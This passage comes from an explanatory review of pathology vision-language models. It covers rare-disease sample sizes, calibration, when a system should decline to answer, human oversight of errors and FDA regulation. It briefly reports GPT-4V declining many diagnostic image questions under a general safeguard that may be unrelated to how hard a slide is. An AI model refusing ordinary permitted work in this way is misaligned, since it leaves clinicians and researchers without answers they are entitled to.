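Nobody can do this calculation from a PathVQA score, which pools questions about organs, stains and many different diseases. Tests built around diagnosis are usually too small. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A multimodal generative AI copilot for human pathology*, tested PathChat on 105 multiple-choice questions covering 54 diagnoses, or about two questions per diagnosis. To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within five points either way, with 95% confidence, researchers need roughly this many cases of the disease:

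n ≈ 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138

At a prevalence of 2%, it would take about 6,900 consecutive cases to find that many.

Errors are most likely on rare diseases, where evidence is also most limited. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 51 pathology VLMs and found that few of their developers report results on uncommon conditions. HiPath, a system that predicts the contents of structured reports, scored 70.2% on common terms and 2.6% on rare ones. Only KEEP's developers had tested their model on tumours in children, using 816 slides from one hospital.

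Medical pretraining could improve these results. UNI, for example, got better at distinguishing cancer types as its training set grew. But however large the pretraining set, hospitals would have to pool confirmed cases to measure the error rate for a particular rare tumour.

### Confidence that matches correctness

A calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. To measure calibration, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is:

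ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here *n_b* is the number of answers in bin *b*, and *N* is the total. If a model's confidence is 90% for every answer and 70% of the answers are right, its ECE is 20 points.

In *MVC-Bench*, Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) measured calibration in medical image classification, so their results are only indirect evidence about VQA. They kept each model frozen and used a few labelled images to learn a prompt for each class. They then tested the model on images from the same dataset or from different ones. For the tissue test across datasets, they learned the prompts on PanNuke and tested on two other datasets.

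| Model | Accuracy, same dataset (%) | ECE, same dataset (points) | Accuracy, other datasets (%) | ECE, other datasets (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLIP | 85.4 | 7.0 | 52.8 | 18.6 |
| Quilt-Net | 86.7 | 6.2 | 46.5 | 28.2 |

Both models became less accurate on the new datasets, but their confidence didn't fall as much. Overconfidence was the more prominent problem for both. Quilt-Net was right less than half the time on the new datasets, and its average confidence there was about 75% if it was overconfident in every confidence bin.

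Sharifdeen and colleagues conclude that medical pretraining generally improves calibration but doesn't guarantee it. Their tissue results can't confirm this for pathology because they include no general model. The closest they have to a matched pair is CLIP and PLIP on retinal photographs, where PLIP's ECE was slightly lower on familiar datasets (3.4 against 3.9 points) and on new ones (12.8 against 15.8). On chest X-rays, two medically pretrained models had ECEs of 7.8 and 24.0 points.

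Developers can also correct a model's confidence after pretraining. Temperature scaling, for example, divides the model's scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. But a correction that works on one dataset may not work on the next. Over 30 comparisons, the correction methods' rankings on the original data and on new data had an average correlation of −0.06. The team's own method lowered the error in ten of twelve settings on familiar data and raised it in the other two, which were the tissue models.

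Calibration also depends on how common the disease is. Take the system with 90% sensitivity and specificity, and suppose it reports 90% confidence in every "yes". On the balanced benchmark this is exactly right, and the odds are 9 to 1. If only the prevalence changes, the odds in the laboratory are:

9 × (0.02 / 0.98) ≈ 0.18

This corresponds to a probability of 0.18 / 1.18, or about 16%, the same figure as before. A laboratory that knows its own prevalence can make this correction without retraining the model, but correcting for a new scanner or a different mix of patients is harder.

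A language model that writes its answers assigns a probability to each token, but a correct diagnosis can be worded in many ways, so the probability of one sentence isn't the probability that the diagnosis is right. None of the 51 systems in Zhang and colleagues' review reports calibrated confidence.

### When a system should decline to answer

With trustworthy probabilities, a system could answer the easy questions and pass the others to a pathologist. The threshold depends on what mistakes cost. If a wrong answer is 20 times as costly as passing on the case, the system should answer only when its chance of being right is above:

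1 − 1/20 = 95%

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence passes a set threshold. An overconfident system will answer too often, so researchers need to report both the share of questions a system answers and its accuracy on those questions, at several thresholds. Zhang and colleagues found that pathology vision-language models don't use selective prediction.

Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4V 52 of their diagnostic questions with only an image. It answered 28 of them, 13 correctly, even though they tried each question up to three times. Its accuracy was 25% if refusals count as errors and 46% if they don't, but neither figure shows whether it declined the questions it would have got wrong. The refusals apparently came from a general safeguard against interpreting medical images, which may be unrelated to how hard a slide is.

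Zhang and colleagues tested two slide models on questions where "none of the above" was the correct answer, and neither model reliably rejected the other options. This matters for diagnostic use because, in a laboratory, the true diagnosis may well be missing from the list.

Rewording a question might expose some doubtful answers. In the same study, rewording questions without changing their meaning changed 8% to 23% of the answers from four systems, with no detectable change in accuracy. A developer could ask each question several ways and send cases with conflicting answers to a pathologist. Consistent answers could still be wrong, since a model can make the same mistake with every wording.

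Medical pretraining may help a model distinguish diseases better and so leave fewer doubtful cases. Developers still have to train and test separately the model's ability to decline to answer when it should, using cases where the image is unreadable, the question doesn't fit the tissue, or the evidence is missing.

### Information that isn't on the slide

Pathologists usually know a patient's age and history and where the tissue came from. When Lu and colleagues gave PathChat this context and radiology findings along with the image, its accuracy on 105 questions rose from 78.1% to 89.5%. LLaVA 1.5, a general model, went from 25.7% to 50.5%. PathChat did much worse with the context alone, so it was combining the context with the image.

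PathChat's 11-point gain is twice what CONCH added over ResNet-50 on PathVQA. The tests differ too much for a precise comparison, but the gain suggests that a developer may get more from supplying the patient's history than from another round of pretraining. The history can include a previous cancer diagnosis, which no image encoder can recover from a patch that shows no trace of it.

In this test, a pathologist had also chosen the region of each slide that contained the answer. In routine use, a system would have to find that region itself or rely on someone who already had a good idea of where to look.

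### Whether people catch the mistakes

A tool with known weaknesses can still be safe if its users notice when it is wrong. Zhang and colleagues argue that written answers make this easier, because a reader can check a false statement, whereas a classifier may give a wrong score without explanation. This advantage depends on the reader going back to the slide, because a fluent description of atypical nuclei can be convincing even when the slide shows none. Models can produce such descriptions without being given an image.

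Pathologists may prefer an assistant's answers without diagnosing better with its help. Lu and colleagues had seven pathologists rank answers from four models, including PathChat, to 260 open-ended questions without knowing which model wrote which answer. The pathologists weren't using PathChat to diagnose patients, so their preference for its answers can't show whether it would have helped or misled them. Correctness was also hard to judge. Two pathologists reviewed the answers separately and then discussed them, but agreed on only 235 of the 260 questions.

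In a more informative experiment, pathologists would diagnose the same cases with and without the assistant, and researchers would count both the errors they correct and the correct diagnoses they abandon when using it. Suppose the pathologists get 900 of 1,000 cases right alone. If the assistant leads them to correct 60 of their 100 errors and abandon 30 correct diagnoses, their accuracy rises from 90% to 93%. But 30 patients get a wrong diagnosis they would otherwise have avoided, and the harm depends heavily on whether those errors are missed cancers or slightly wrong grades.

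Such an experiment has to include enough cases where the assistant is wrong to measure how often people follow its wrong answers. It also needs realistic working conditions, because a pathologist with ten minutes for a slide may catch an error they would miss at the end of a long list of cases.

### What regulators have authorized

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes medical devices for stated uses. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive after August 2026 that the agency has authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that uses generative AI. Systems like PathChat, which write free-text answers to open questions about slides, are therefore not among the authorized devices. The FDA's public list of AI devices couldn't confirm this on its own, because the agency says the list is not comprehensive and was still exploring how to tag products built on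 large language models.

Authorized pathology tools do narrower jobs than visual question answering. Innolitics, a consultancy, counted 51 AI authorizations in pathology and neighbouring fields in *AI/ML in Digital Pathology and the Software-as-an-IVD Paradigm* (2026). In August 2026, Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Clearance to Leica Biosystems' Digital Pathology Products* reported clearances that included software for checking image quality.

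FDA authorization can limit a tool to a narrow use, as it did for ArteraAI Prostate, authorized on July 31, 2025 (FDA, 2025). According to the FDA's decision summary, the software is for men aged 55 or older whose cancer has not spread, and it is used only after a pathologist has found prostate cancer. It analyses H&E biopsy slides from an approved scanner and rates the patient's ten-year risks of metastasis and of death from the cancer as low, intermediate or high. A pathologist approves the report before it goes to the treating doctor.

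The evidence also concerned patients' outcomes, not agreement with benchmark answers. In a study of 886 patients at three American sites, the ten-year risk of metastasis was 28.1% in the high-risk category and 3.3% in the low-risk category. But the same category may not indicate the same risk for all patients. In the low-risk category, the estimated risk was 9.0% for African American patients and 2.9% for others. The study included only 72 African American patients, so the size of the difference is very uncertain, and the FDA tells users to consider this small number.

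ArteraAI Breast later went through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* places it under the same regulation, which covers software that analyses digital images for cancer prognosis.

A breakthrough designation can speed up the development and review of a promising device, but it doesn't authorize a company to market it. Modella AI announced in January 2025 that PathChat DX, an extension of PathChat, had received one. BioPharma BoardRoom's *Techcyte Integrates Modella AI's PathChat™ into Fusion Research Platform* nevertheless describes PathChat DX as for research use only. Artera announced the designation for ArteraAI Prostate before the product was authorized, and said only that the designation "may expedite" the process.

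The rules for generative devices are still at an early stage. On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which proposed evaluating these devices somewhat as medical schools and hospitals evaluate doctors, with benchmark tests followed by clinical confirmation. The agency also asked whether more uncertainty before marketing would be acceptable if companies monitored their devices closely afterwards. According to the agency's page for the paper, it is neither draft nor final guidance. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reported that the paper had received hundreds of comments by early November.

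The law firm Covington explains in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that a manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished device, not just the pretrained foundation model inside it. A company therefore could not rely on published results for UNI or CONCH to show that its own question-answering product works. Responsibility for later failures is also in dispute. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing healthcare providers want the makers held responsible for safety and performance.

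### Supervised uses

The FDA paper grades risk by how strongly software directs an action and how much harm a wrong output could do. Archive search is a good early use by both measures. A pathologist with an unusual slide can search for similar cases and compare the images and confirmed diagnoses directly. A poor match usually wastes a little time. The main problem is that an encoder may return slides from the same hospital instead of slides with the same disease, so users need to see where each match came from.

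Education is also a reasonable use. Lu and colleagues suggest that an assistant could give trainees expert-level guidance where teachers are scarce. But trainees are less able than experts to spot a plausible mistake. The risk is lower with teaching cases that have confirmed diagnoses, where trainees can compare the assistant's explanation with an expert's.

When a model helps draft a pathology report, the pathologist should ideally examine the slide first. The model can then turn those findings into a report, which the pathologist can check against what they saw. If the model drafts the report directly from the slide, the pathologist starts from the draft's conclusion and may look less carefully for anything else. *A Systematic Literature Review on Integrated Deep Learning and Multiagent Vision-Language Frameworks* (Ali, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) found that research had only begun to address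 generating reports from whole slides, and that systems did not yet combine image analysis and writing reliably. A draft also saves time only if checking it properly is quicker than writing the report.

Before deciding whether to use a system for diagnosis, a laboratory could run it on consecutive cases, hide its answers from the pathologists, and compare those answers with the final diagnoses. This would measure the system's error rates and calibration on the laboratory's own scanners and at its own disease prevalence, without affecting any patient. For rare diseases, the laboratory would have to run the test for a long time or combine its results with those of other hospitals to get enough cases.
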